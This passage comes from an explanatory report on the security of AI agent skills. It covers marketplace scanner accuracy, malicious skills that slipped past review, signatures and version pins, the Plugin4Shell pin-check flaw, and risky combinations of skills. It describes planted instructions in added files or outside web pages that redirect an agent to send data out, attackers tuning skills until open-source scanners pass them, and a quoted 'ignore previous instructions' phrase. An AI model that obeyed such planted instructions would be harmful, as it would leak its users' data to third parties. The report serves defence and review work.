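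If an organisation uses open publishing, a scan can take the place of a human reviewer and may be the only check a skill gets before it reaches every colleague. Neither of Anthropic's two guides to the scanner gives figures for how many malicious skills it catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

### Different scanners, different answers

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, scanners had flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23% of those on skills.sh and 6% of those on SkillsDirectory, another marketplace. If every flagged skill were malicious, ClawHub's share of malicious skills would be about four times the share that Koi found in its first audit.

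Much of the gap between marketplaces' reported risk comes from their choice of scanner. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on both marketplaces, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh, whereas the marketplaces' own figures make ClawHub look twice as risky. A scanner the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% on ClawHub and 27.3% on skills.sh.

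Scanners also disagree about individual skills. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, 8,402 (31%) were flagged by at least one. Of those, 72% were flagged by only one scanner. All five flagged only 33 skills, so a company that refused skills only when all five agreed would refuse almost nothing, while one that refused every flagged skill would lose nearly a third of the catalogue.

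Koc and colleagues found that scanners also disagreed on ClawHub, where 81.9% of flagged skills had a flag from only one of three scanners. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and a set of pattern rules 6.6%. They argue that the tools disagree because they check for different things. Their best evidence comes from the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious in its final verdict. VirusTotal, which checks for known malware, had flagged 150 of these, while SkillSpector, which checks for risky instructions and excessive access, had flagged only 14.

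This explanation is plausible, but it comes from employees of NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and of the OpenClaw Foundation, whose marketplace uses it. It shows how two accurate scanners could disagree, but not that these scanners are accurate, because a language model, not people, produced the verdicts in the data. Even a single scanner's rate can change a lot. In March, VirusTotal marked 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned as failures. By the end of May, after the collection had grown about fourfold, it flagged fewer than 8%, a drop that neither study explains.

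Users who read ClawHub's labels closely can distinguish a skill's risk level from its audit status. OpenClaw explains that the risk level describes how much power a skill has, while the audit status indicates how the user should respond. A skill that publishes posts to a company's account may be marked "Review" with medium risk only because it can act for the company.

### False alarms, including on official skills

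A skill that looks alarming on its own may make sense as part of a larger project. A skill that reads cloud passwords, for example, is less surprising in a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare a sample of skills with the repositories around them. Both Cisco's scanner and the researchers' own had rated these skills as high risk. Of the 2,887 cases they could evaluate, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

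This is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 skills were safe. The model saw only short extracts from each repository. Two people checked 18 of the repositories and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small is consistent with up to about 15% of the full set being harmful. A respectable repository can also contain a harmful skill, as AIR showed when it got its test skill into a popular collection. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a repository look harmless.

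Scanners also flag skills from well-known publishers. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, describes running SkillSpector, without its language model, on the skills in use at the company Workloft. The scanner cleared 15, rated 23 as needing caution and marked 15 "do not install". Almost all of the skills marked "do not install" were official vendor plugins, including a skill for writing skills. One high-severity finding was a false alarm, raised when the scanner flagged the phrase "ignore previous instructions" as an attack. The phrase appeared in a safety instruction telling the agent to treat any folder with that name as a mere label.

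Dismissing these alarms because the skills were official would assume that official skills are safe, which is the question at issue. Someone has to read the flagged lines, as Workloft did more thoroughly in November. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports 276 high or critical findings across 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob read every finding and judged that none was malicious, seven accurately described risky settings or habits, and 269 (97.5%) were false alarms. The scanner also blocked nine of the ten harmful skills they planted as a test.

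In September, Churchill advised readers never to let the scanner block installations automatically. By November, Workloft had a check that runs before a skill goes into its skills folder and stops on any high or critical finding. This is workable for a small company willing to read the findings. In a large company, employees who see a false alarm nearly every time may soon learn to click past the warnings.

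NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends blocking a release with a high or critical finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. This advice suits a skill's author, who can change the text. A company that installs someone else's skill can usually only accept the finding, edit its own copy or decide not to use the skill.

Many false alarms concern things that useful software has to do. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 findings behind wrongly blocked skills, and 36% were about access to passwords, settings or other local data. One blocked skill makes phone calls for its user through a service called ClawCall. A scanner flagged the skill for sending its access key to ClawCall, which had issued the key for that purpose.

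### What a pass is worth

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 80 of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Passed | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not malicious | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Malicious share | 7.5% | 0.22% | 1% |

A user who picks a skill at random has a 1% chance of getting a malicious one. Picking only from skills that passed the scan lowers that chance to 0.22%. The scan is well worth having because it removes more than three-quarters of the risk, but 20 malicious skills now carry a "Pass".

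Most flags are still wrong, since only 80 of the 1,070 flagged skills are malicious. That share falls as malicious skills get rarer. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of the skills in their collection were malicious, and at that rate only about one flag in 79 would be right.

Now suppose attackers run the scanner themselves and publish a skill only once they have a version that usually passes. Anyone can do this with SkillSpector or Cisco's scanner, because both are open source. If the scanner now catches only 10 of the 100 malicious skills, then malicious skills make up 1% of those that pass (90 of 9,000) and 1% of those flagged (10 of 1,000). That is the same rate as before the scan, so neither result changes how likely a skill is to be malicious.

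In general, if *c* is the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches and *f* is the share of other skills that it wrongly flags, a pass multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*). This is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, in the first case and 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, in the second, where a pass leaves the odds unchanged. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills is likewise useless if it also flags 90% of the others, so judging a scanner requires both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate.

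### How accurate the scanners are

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They tried three different models in each scanner that uses a language model, so some results in the table are ranges. The last column applies the formula to a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious share of passed skills |
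|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own pattern rules | 7.4% | 0% | 0.93% |
| Cisco's scanner, without a model | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.73% |
| SkillSpector, without a model | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.58% |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.30% |
| SkillSpector, with a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% | 0.08–0.34% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% | 0.15–0.22% |
| Cisco's scanner, with a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% | 0.06–0.14% |
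| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% | About 0.08% |

On these results, a pass from a scanner that uses a language model is valuable evidence that a skill is safe, but a pass from ClawHub's pattern rules is very little evidence. A flag from those rules is still worth taking seriously, because they never flagged a harmless skill.

SkillSpector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on what share of the scanned skills are malicious. NVIDIA states that adding a language model raises precision to about 87%. Yang and colleagues measured 86% with GPT-5.4, but 60% of their test skills were malicious. In a marketplace where 1% are malicious, only about 4% of SkillSpector's flags would be correct at the same catch and false-alarm rates. On ClawHub, SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of skills.

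Other tests gave much worse results. *SKILLLITE* tested SkillSpector on the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and on 299 harmless ones. Without a language model, SkillSpector caught 15.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 13.7% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. If 1% of all skills were malicious, a skill that passed would still have a 0.97% chance of being malicious. Adding a small language model didn't help. SkillSpector then caught 20.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 20.7% of the harmless ones.

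Scanners also miss many malicious skills from unfamiliar sources. In one such test in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), SkillSpector without a model caught none of the malicious skills, and Cisco's scanner caught 2.5%. With one of the three models Yang and colleagues used, even skill-vetter, one of the strongest scanners in the table, missed 71% of the malicious skills in a collection they had not used before. Marketplaces constantly receive new kinds of skills, so these results may reflect ordinary use better than those in the table.

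The choice of harmless skills matters as much. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, caught 85% of malicious skills but also flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones, about four times the false-alarm rate that Yang and colleagues found. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 of 4,000 harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. It ranked among the best scanners on the real attacks from ClawHub alone, probably because so many of those attacks used the same trick.

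A scanner may give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times on the same skills with the same model. In one set of real-world skills, SkillSpector's verdict changed at least once for 57.4% of skills and AI-Infra-Guard's for 64.3%, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Anthropic stores each scan result and returns it if someone uploads the same skill again. This stops people from resubmitting a skill until it passes, but it also stops users from checking whether a second scan would give a different result.

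When scanners with a language model missed an attack, the model had often identified the harmful part but rated it as minor or dismissed it. This may be fairly easy to improve. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to its model, and in one test with GPT-5.4 the average number of false alarms among 150 harmless skills fell from 66 to 9, and the scanner also missed fewer attacks.

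People also disagree about what counts as malicious. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 confirmed skills using a stricter standard, which required evidence of intent to harm the user, they accepted only 95 as malicious, judged 34 harmless, and classified the rest as risky or unclear. By that standard, the confirmed rate in that collection would fall from 0.16% to about 0.10%. SkillSpector would still have missed most of the malicious skills, because in *SKILLLITE* it flagged only about 25 of the 157, which is at most about a quarter of the 95.

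### Malicious skills that passed

Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the marketplace had not blocked, although VirusTotal and ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan, were screening skills at the time. Two stole data from Macs and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, which researchers had described months before. ClawHub's audit had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other. The security company JFrog had exposed another skill, which installed data-stealing malware, in March, but users could still download that skill in mid-May.

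The other two were financial schemes. One was presented as an adviser on banks and brokers but recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's website each time, so a reviewer who read the whole folder could not have known what it would recommend. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a plan to push up the price of a new token and sell at a profit. A scanner that looks for malware may find nothing wrong with either, because the harm comes from serving the publisher's interests over the user's.

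Unit 42's five cases show that attacks got through in practice, but they give no rate because Unit 42 does not say how many skills it searched. Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against such skills. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts behind them. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits have also got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

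ClawHub has since added SkillSpector and Tencent's scanner to its audits. Tencent's scanner can't read compiled Python files, so until Tencent fixes this, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains one. Companies could likewise reject skills with files that neither their scanner nor their reviewers can read.

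## Signatures, version pins and later changes

A reviewer may read a skill once, and agents may then use it for months. The review helps only if agents run what the reviewer read, which is the fourth premise of the argument from "official" to "safe". Hashes, signatures and version pins can detect or prevent some later changes to a skill, but none of them covers every kind.

### Hashes, signatures and pins

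A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file or folder, and it changes if any of the contents do. A security team that records the hash of a skill it has reviewed can recalculate it later on any employee's machine to check whether the files are still the same. The team should keep its own record of the hash, because someone who replaced the files on the download page could also have replaced a hash published there.

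A signature ties a hash to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the publisher's name. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It does not show that the signer read them, that they are harmless, or that they are the latest version. An old version with a known weakness normally keeps its valid signature after the publisher releases a better one.

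A pin sets which version the client downloads. For Copilot plugins, a pin is a full 40-character commit identifier, a hash that the version-control program Git assigns to each saved state of a repository. A version label such as "v1.2" is weaker, because the repository's owner can move the label to different files. A pin applies only when the client downloads the files, so it doesn't protect against later edits on the employee's computer.

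Attackers can also use software that other people have signed. Ahmed (2026), in *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer*, reports that the campaign behind the fake "improved" coding skills used a signed updater for Notepad++, a text editor, to install malware. The signature was evidence of who made the updater, but not of how the skill would use it.

### How NVIDIA verifies a skill

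NVIDIA runs a series of checks on its own skills before publishing them as "NVIDIA-Verified". It first checks the skill's format and licence, looks for personal data and suspicious characters, and runs its SkillSpector scanner. The skill's author must fix any high-risk finding or record why it is acceptable, so a verified skill can still have a high-risk finding that someone accepted.

NVIDIA then compares the skill with those already in its catalogue to avoid publishing the same capability under two names. This mainly keeps the catalogue tidy, but it also saves users from guessing which of two similar skills the company maintains.

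The next step is to evaluate the skill by having agents attempt a set of tasks in an isolated environment, with and without it. In a hypothetical case, an agent that completed 14 of 20 tasks without the skill and 17 with it would have gained three tasks from the skill. NVIDIA does not consider a skill ready if it fails to improve the agent's performance, even if it passed every security check.

The author also completes a skill card, a document that lists the skill's owner, licence, intended use, known risks and output format. NVIDIA then signs the whole folder, and the user or their automated build system verifies the signature before installing the skill.

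A skill card can save a reviewer a lot of time, but it does not remove the need for manual auditing. If the card is in the signed folder, nobody can alter it without breaking the signature. However, the skill's author writes the card, and nothing in it stops the skill from doing something the card leaves out. NVIDIA suggests in the announcement of its verified skills that, because of the card, "no manual auditing per install is required", but in its own checklist it tells users to read the card and the scan report before they enable a skill.

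According to the description of the process, the signature by default covers everything except the signature file itself, but the security scan skips the folders for evaluation material and certain other files. NVIDIA's signing guide, however, recommends scanning the complete folder. Unless the scan report lists the files it covered, a user can't assume from a valid signature that SkillSpector examined every signed file.

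"Verified" may also mean different things for different skills. The announcement defines it as catalogued, scanned, signed and documented, and describes evaluation as "the next layer", but the current documentation requires evaluation before release. A user who wants to know whether NVIDIA tested a skill can look for its benchmark report, because the label alone may not show this.

### Files added after signing

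A signature check can be strict or lenient about unsigned files. According to NVIDIA's signing guide, a strict check should fail if someone has added files to the folder. The guide recommends strict checks for production, but both sample commands in the announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files.

Suppose a signed skill tells the agent to read every file in its `references` folder before starting work. Someone with access to an employee's computer adds a file to that folder with an instruction to send the results to an outside address. The strict signature check fails because of the extra file, but the lenient one passes because it verifies only the signed files, which are unchanged. The agent then reads the new instruction.

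Companies can have good reasons to allow extra files, such as adding their own notes to a vendor's skill, and NVIDIA's guide provides for this. But a developer who copies the command from the announcement runs the lenient check without having decided to allow extra files. A log entry reading "signature verified" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also records which check ran.

The table shows how the two kinds of check, and a pin that the client enforces correctly, deal with different changes after a review.

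| Change after the review | Strict signature check | Check that ignores unsigned files | Pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a signed file on the computer | Fails | Fails | No effect |
| Someone adds a file on the computer | Fails | Passes | No effect |
| The publisher signs and releases a new version | Passes | Passes | Client keeps fetching the old version |
| A thief without the signing key releases an edited version | Fails | Fails | Client keeps fetching the old version |
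| An outside page that the skill reads changes | Passes | Passes | No effect |

A failed signature check doesn't always mean an attack. GitHub's skill installer writes the source and version into SKILL.md, which would presumably break a signature that covers this file. An internal wrapper made by editing a signed skill will also fail the check. NVIDIA advises users to repeat the check after any local change, but the publisher's signature can't verify the whole folder once a company has deliberately edited the skill. The company would then need its own hash or signature for the edited version.

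Users also need to be sure they have the right certificate. In NVIDIA's guide, users download it from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. Someone who gained control of that repository could replace the skills, their signatures and the certificate together, and the check would still succeed for anyone who then downloaded all three. A company can reduce this risk by downloading the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through a separate channel, and using that saved copy for later checks.

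### Automatic updates

Automatic updates can replace the version of a skill that a reviewer approved with one that nobody in the organisation has read. Many people have learned to leave these updates on, which is good advice for most software.

According to GitHub, Copilot's command-line tool updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a folder the user trusts. A reviewer could approve a plugin on Monday, and an employee could be running different instructions on Tuesday just by opening the program. Users can switch these updates off. They can also switch them on for marketplaces they have added themselves, but a project's settings can't do this for them. This restriction is sensible because otherwise someone who shared a project could decide when its users received new plugin code.

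A signed skill can still change after a company has reviewed it. NVIDIA synchronises its catalogue every day with the product teams that own the skills, so a company could review one version and download another the next morning. Both versions would pass the signature check because NVIDIA signed both.

Attackers can publish a harmless version of a skill first and a harmful update later, as the imitators of Paperclip did. Removing a harmful skill from a marketplace often doesn't remove every copy. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* warns that the imitators' instructions can remain in other repositories and on users' machines, and that anyone who installed one of the skills has to remove it by hand. Pinning a version after the skill turned malicious wouldn't help these users, because it would keep them on the harmful version.

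### A new owner for the source repository

A skill's address can stay the same while control of the skill passes to someone else. The original author may hand over the project, an attacker may take over a maintainer's account, or a stranger may obtain an address the author has abandoned. Users who follow the old link then get files from someone they never chose to trust.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* summarizes the company's earlier SkillJacking investigation, stating that "925 skills already in use were hijacked" through the repositories behind them and that this affected 134,000 agents. Taken literally, this means someone took over the repositories, not just that a takeover was possible. But the summary does not make clear whether attackers did this or AIR's researchers did it as a test, as they had with their landing-page skill in June. The figure is therefore better evidence that control of a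 skill's source can change hands than that attackers had used all 925 skills against people.

134,000 agents would average about 145 per skill. Some skills may have been much more popular, but a typical one probably had few users who would notice a new owner and warn the others.

A takeover doesn't by itself change copies already installed. It becomes dangerous when people update or reinstall, or when a new user follows the link. A pin helps because the new owner can't put different files under the old commit identifier. If the new owner removes the old commit, a correct client should report an error, which is inconvenient but much safer than installing whatever replaced it. An organisation can avoid that interruption by keeping its own copy of the reviewed files.

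A signature would reveal the takeover only if the previous owner had signed the skill and kept the key elsewhere, and users checked the signature. If most skills from a source are unsigned, an unsigned new version won't seem unusual to users.

### Outside pages that a skill reads

A skill can change its behaviour while every file in its folder stays the same if it contains an instruction to read a web page and follow the directions there. Hoppe describes this as a difference between the time of review and the time of use. AIR used this gap in June, when it changed the page behind its test skill after people had installed the skill.

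The Hacker News explains that an agent gives a skill's instructions roughly the same authority as a request from the user. If a skill sends the agent to a web page for further instructions, the agent may treat those the same way. Whoever writes the page can then direct the agent without writing any part of the skill, and a hash, signature or version pin for the skill's folder will not detect changes to the page.

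Anthropic tells reviewers to search a skill for web addresses and confirm that each one leads to the expected domain. This check can expose an address that merely contains a familiar name, but the text at the right domain may still change after the review.

Often the simplest remedy is to copy the page's contents into the skill's folder. The same hash then covers the text and the rest of the skill, so changing the text requires a new version. This works for a style guide or setup instructions, but not for information that has to be current, such as the exchange rates used by a currency conversion skill. Having a script fetch the rates and accept only numbers would be safer than having the agent read a page of prose, although a wrong rate would still produce a wrong result.

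The same problem arises when a script installs the newest version of a library each time it runs, or when a skill uses an MCP server that someone else operates, such as the accounting vendor's `ledger` server in the finance team's "quarterly-report" skill.

### A colleague's new version

An employee can accidentally change a company's production agents by uploading a new version of a skill. Each request to Anthropic's API can specify which version of a skill to use. If it doesn't, the agent uses the latest one. Anthropic warns that a new version uploaded by anyone in the workspace then "immediately changes what production agents run".

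Suppose the analyst uploads a draft of "quarterly-report" one evening to try out a new layout. Overnight, an automated job that doesn't specify a version runs the draft. The directors receive the resulting report the next morning, and the analyst doesn't know that anyone else has used the draft. Someone who had stolen the analyst's account could spread a harmful version in the same way. Anthropic's scanner doesn't cover skills uploaded like this, so it wouldn't stop either version.

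Anthropic recommends pinning production agents to a specific version and using the latest one only for development and testing. It also tells companies to give every update a full security review, and to keep the previous version so they can return to it if the new one fails. With a pin in place, the analyst's draft would not have taken effect until someone chose to release it.

The company can also calculate a hash of each reviewed skill and compare it with the files at deployment, as Anthropic advises. This takes some extra work, but the company then doesn't have to rely on the client to have fetched the right files. The events of September 2026 showed the need for this check.

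### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September, AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they installed was that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin.

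GitHub's reference page for Copilot plugins describes pinned installations as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which let a repository's owner change the code that a tag or branch name refers to. Users had good reason to rely on that, but a company that had reviewed, approved and correctly pinned a plugin could still have received code that nobody had examined. According to AIR, the victim didn't need to click on anything.

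A marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's computer uses the pin to install the files. Each agent's maker therefore has to fix its own program. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR has a commercial interest here too, and it states in its report that customers of its own marketplace were not affected. Still, the vendors' responses are good evidence that the flaw was real. Anthropic confirmed to AIR that it had fixed Claude Code, and OpenAI's public list of changes to Codex includes a new check of this kind. AIR's claim that the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable" reflects how many people use the four products, but an attacker could reach only those with a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled.

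Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September. The table combines its findings with later information about Copilot.

| Agent | First fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by 27 September | Unclear in early December |
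| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix the program, which it is retiring |

Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists many small corrections for 25 to 28 November but none to the pin check. GitHub could still have fixed the flaw earlier or without announcing it. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179, for example, don't mention Anthropic's fix. A company that uses Copilot should ask GitHub and, until it has an answer, compare the installed files with its own record.

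Companies could easily have missed the problem. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, which many companies use to decide what to update. An administrator who read Claude Code's release notes in June would have seen no sign that the update was urgent.

In November, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators require Copilot skills, hooks, MCP servers and other additions to be installed through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This should make it harder for employees to add unrecorded copies of skills, and the company can pin what a plugin contains. But it also makes the company more dependent on Copilot to install the pinned version.

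### What pinning costs

Pinning a version blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If the publisher fixes a vulnerability, pinned users keep the vulnerable version until someone changes the pin. This delay can be dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the vulnerability.

An invented example compares the risk of installing a malicious update with the risk of running an outdated version. A publisher releases 20 updates a year, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of being malicious. A company that installs every update automatically has about a 1% chance per year of receiving a malicious one. Two of the updates, at the end of April and the end of August, fix weaknesses. Each day that a company goes without one of these fixes after its release, it has a one in 10,000 chance of an attack.

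| Policy | Chance of a malicious update | Chance of an attack through an old weakness | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every update at once | 1% | About 0% | About 1% |
| Pin, and review each update within 30 days | 0% if the review catches everything | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Pin, and never update | 0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

With these figures, pinning is the best policy if the company keeps up with its reviews and by far the worst if it forgets about them. If the reviews caught only half of the malicious updates, the total for the second policy would rise to about 1.1%, slightly worse than installing every update immediately. Many companies may end up with the third policy without choosing it, since copied skills already tend to miss later corrections and a pin blocks them by design.

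Waiting a short time before installing an update is a possible compromise, because other people may find any problem first. This would have worked against the Paperclip imitators' Python packages, which researchers caught within hours, but would have done little against their skills, which went unnoticed for weeks. The benefit of waiting depends on how much others inspect the update in the meantime, and skills still receive much less inspection than ordinary software packages.

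Pinning makes each review easier because the reviewer knows exactly which version the company is using and can ask for a list of every line that has changed since. Reading only those lines, a reviewer can check an urgent repair in a few minutes, but may miss a risk that depends on the unchanged text. For example, a new instruction to "send the file to the usual address" may look harmless unless the reviewer also reads the old line that gives that address.

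## When a genuine skill is unsafe in a particular workplace

A genuine skill may still be unsafe in a particular workplace, even if a competent reviewer has read every file and the client has installed exactly those files. When it is unsafe, the argument from "official" to "safe" fails at its fifth premise, that what is acceptable in general is acceptable here. The skill may have more authority than its task needs, be dangerous in combination with other skills or tools, or contain instructions that are wrong for the workplace.

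### One skill, two teams

In an invented example, a software company publishes this skill:

```markdown
---
name: document-export
description: Exports documents as PDFs. Use when the user wants to
  export or share a document.
---

1. Collect the document and every file it links to.
2. Upload them to our converter, which returns a PDF.
3. Save the PDF and give the user a link that anyone can open.
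```

A marketing team uses a skill for brochures, and a hospital team uses the same skill for discharge letters, which summarise a patient's stay. The two copies have the same hash.

| | Marketing team | Hospital team |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Brochures and press releases, all public | Letters that name patients and link to their test results |
| Credentials | An account that opens the marketing folder | A shared account that opens every ward's records |
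| Network access | Any website, which the team needs for its work | Any website, because nobody restricted the agent |
| Consequence of a mistake | An old photograph appears in a brochure | A stranger reads a patient's diagnosis |

The open link in line 3 suits the marketing team, which wants people to read its brochures, but at the hospital it makes a medical record public. If the hospital blocked the converter's address, the letters would stay inside the hospital, but the skill would stop working.

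A contract determines whether the publisher may receive the letters at all. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that under HIPAA, "business associate agreements" define how a vendor may use patient information on a hospital's behalf. A reviewer who reads only the skill's folder can't tell whether this hospital has such an agreement with this publisher.

### More authority than the task needs

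When a nurse asks to export one letter, line 1 also has the agent collect and upload the linked test results. The nurse didn't ask for that, and the PDF may not need them.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) searched 68,312 public skills for actions like this. Its program maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, writes user requests that would lead to those steps, and runs the skill with and without each suspicious step. A step counts as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. The program found excessive steps in 6,590 skills (9.6%), and a manual check of 300 of these confirmed about 94% of them. Written instructions caused the problem in 5,541 skills and code in 1,498; some skills had both.

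The same step can be proper for one request and excessive for another. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a skill analyses a software project and sends its report to an outside address. That is fine if the user asked for the report to go there, but not if the user wanted a local summary of recent changes. When Wu and colleagues removed the excessive steps from a set of skills, agents completed only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they instead made each step depend on what the user had asked for, agents completed all 249, and excessive actions in the tests fell from 472 to 54.

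The 9.6% includes deliberately malicious skills as well as careless ones, so it isn't a rate for well-meant skills alone.

Lakera, a company that sells security products for AI systems, gives a much higher figure. It collected 4,310 OpenClaw skills, analysed 221 in depth, and reported "OAuth over-provisioning" in 70.1% of those 221. OAuth is a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Lakera counted a skill as over-provisioned if it requested more access than it needed, such as full control of a code repository when read access was enough.

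Lakera does not explain how it chose the 221 skills. If it picked the ones that looked risky, 70.1% would overstate the problem across the marketplace. The figure also measures something different from the 9.6%. Lakera would count a skill that requests permission to delete files but never deletes any, while Wu and colleagues counted only excessive actions. Unused permissions still matter because an attacker who exploits a weakness in the skill could use them.

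Phone apps have to ask separately for access to the camera, contacts and so on. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), separate permissions like these remain uncommon for agents. The hospital may therefore have to restrict the whole agent, or the account it uses, to limit one skill.

### Skills that are dangerous together

Suppose the hospital team has two more skills. "Record-summary" reads patient records and has no instructions to send anything. "Team-update" posts messages to a chat channel and has no instructions to read records. A reviewer approves the former because nothing leaves the hospital and the latter because it handles nothing private. Then:

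1. A doctor asks the agent to summarise the morning's admissions and let the team know.
2. The agent uses record-summary, which brings names and diagnoses into the conversation.
3. That text is still in the agent's context window when it loads team-update.
4. The agent writes its message from the text and posts it to a channel that outside contractors can read.

In its review checklist, Anthropic tells reviewers to consider the combined risk when a skill uses both file-reading and network tools. Here, each review covers only one of those two kinds of tool.

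*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) splits the risk of such a path into the probability that the agent follows it in a given context and the probability that following it causes harm. Suppose agents in both teams combine the two skills in one session out of 50. If half of the hospital's resulting messages reveal private patient information, one session in 100 causes a leak. The marketing team has almost nothing private to reveal, so its risk is close to zero even though its agents combine the same skills just as often.

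*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common risky pairs of skills are, using 651 ClawHub skills that had no dangerous combination of abilities on their own. A program flagged such a combination in 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs, most often reading files and sending data. Many of these matches were false alarms, because the program also reacted to text that only mentioned an ability. A person checked 200 matches and upheld about 18% after weighting, from which the paper projects that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. That person had already seen the verdicts of two language models, which may have influenced the result.

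Even 4% adds up quickly. Someone with 20 such skills has 190 pairs, of which about eight would be risky.

A risky pair doesn't always lead to harm. Wang and colleagues openly asked models to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Six models from other companies agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, but in only 11 of 18 with a risky pair, so the pair did not make them more willing. These trials are weak evidence about accidents like the one at the hospital, where the doctor's request is innocent and the model has no obvious reason to refuse.

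### How SkillProbe looks for chains

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that includes a test for dangerous chains of skills. The audit first checks each skill for malicious patterns and compares its documentation with what its code does. It then labels the skill by the risky material it can pass on, such as passwords or unchecked text from outside, and by the risky things it does with material it receives, such as running commands or sending data over a network. Nine rules define which labels are dangerous together. For example, a skill that passes on private data and a skill that sends data out match the rule for data theft. Because it compares labels, the audit doesn't have to try every combination of skills.

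In March 2026 the researchers audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. They found no issues in 9.9% of the skills, passed 59.8% with minor findings, and gave 30.4% a "conditional" verdict, which calls for a closer look. The researchers write that over 90% failed "rigorous auditing", but that figure includes the 59.8% their own audit passed. The verdicts also varied with the model used. When eight models each audited the 20 most downloaded skills, the share of conditional verdicts ranged from 5% to 45%.

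The audit found 499 skills with at least one risky link, and the researchers drew 75,373 connections among them. A connection joins any two skills with the same type of risk, whether or not one could pass anything to the other, so the total is not a count of dangerous chains. For example, the study reports 28,441 connections for "fact poisoning", in which misleading text ends up in an agent's saved settings or memory. That is exactly the number of pairs among 239 skills, as one would expect if the researchers had joined every skill with that label to every other. The result is good evidence that the parts of a chain are common among popular skills, but not that agents often combine them.

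### Instructions that are wrong for the workplace

A skill can use only the access it needs, work well with other skills and still contain the wrong instructions for the people who rely on it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents often apply plausible guidance mechanically, even when its assumptions no longer hold. A discharge skill written at one hospital might refer patients to a follow-up clinic that another hospital doesn't have.

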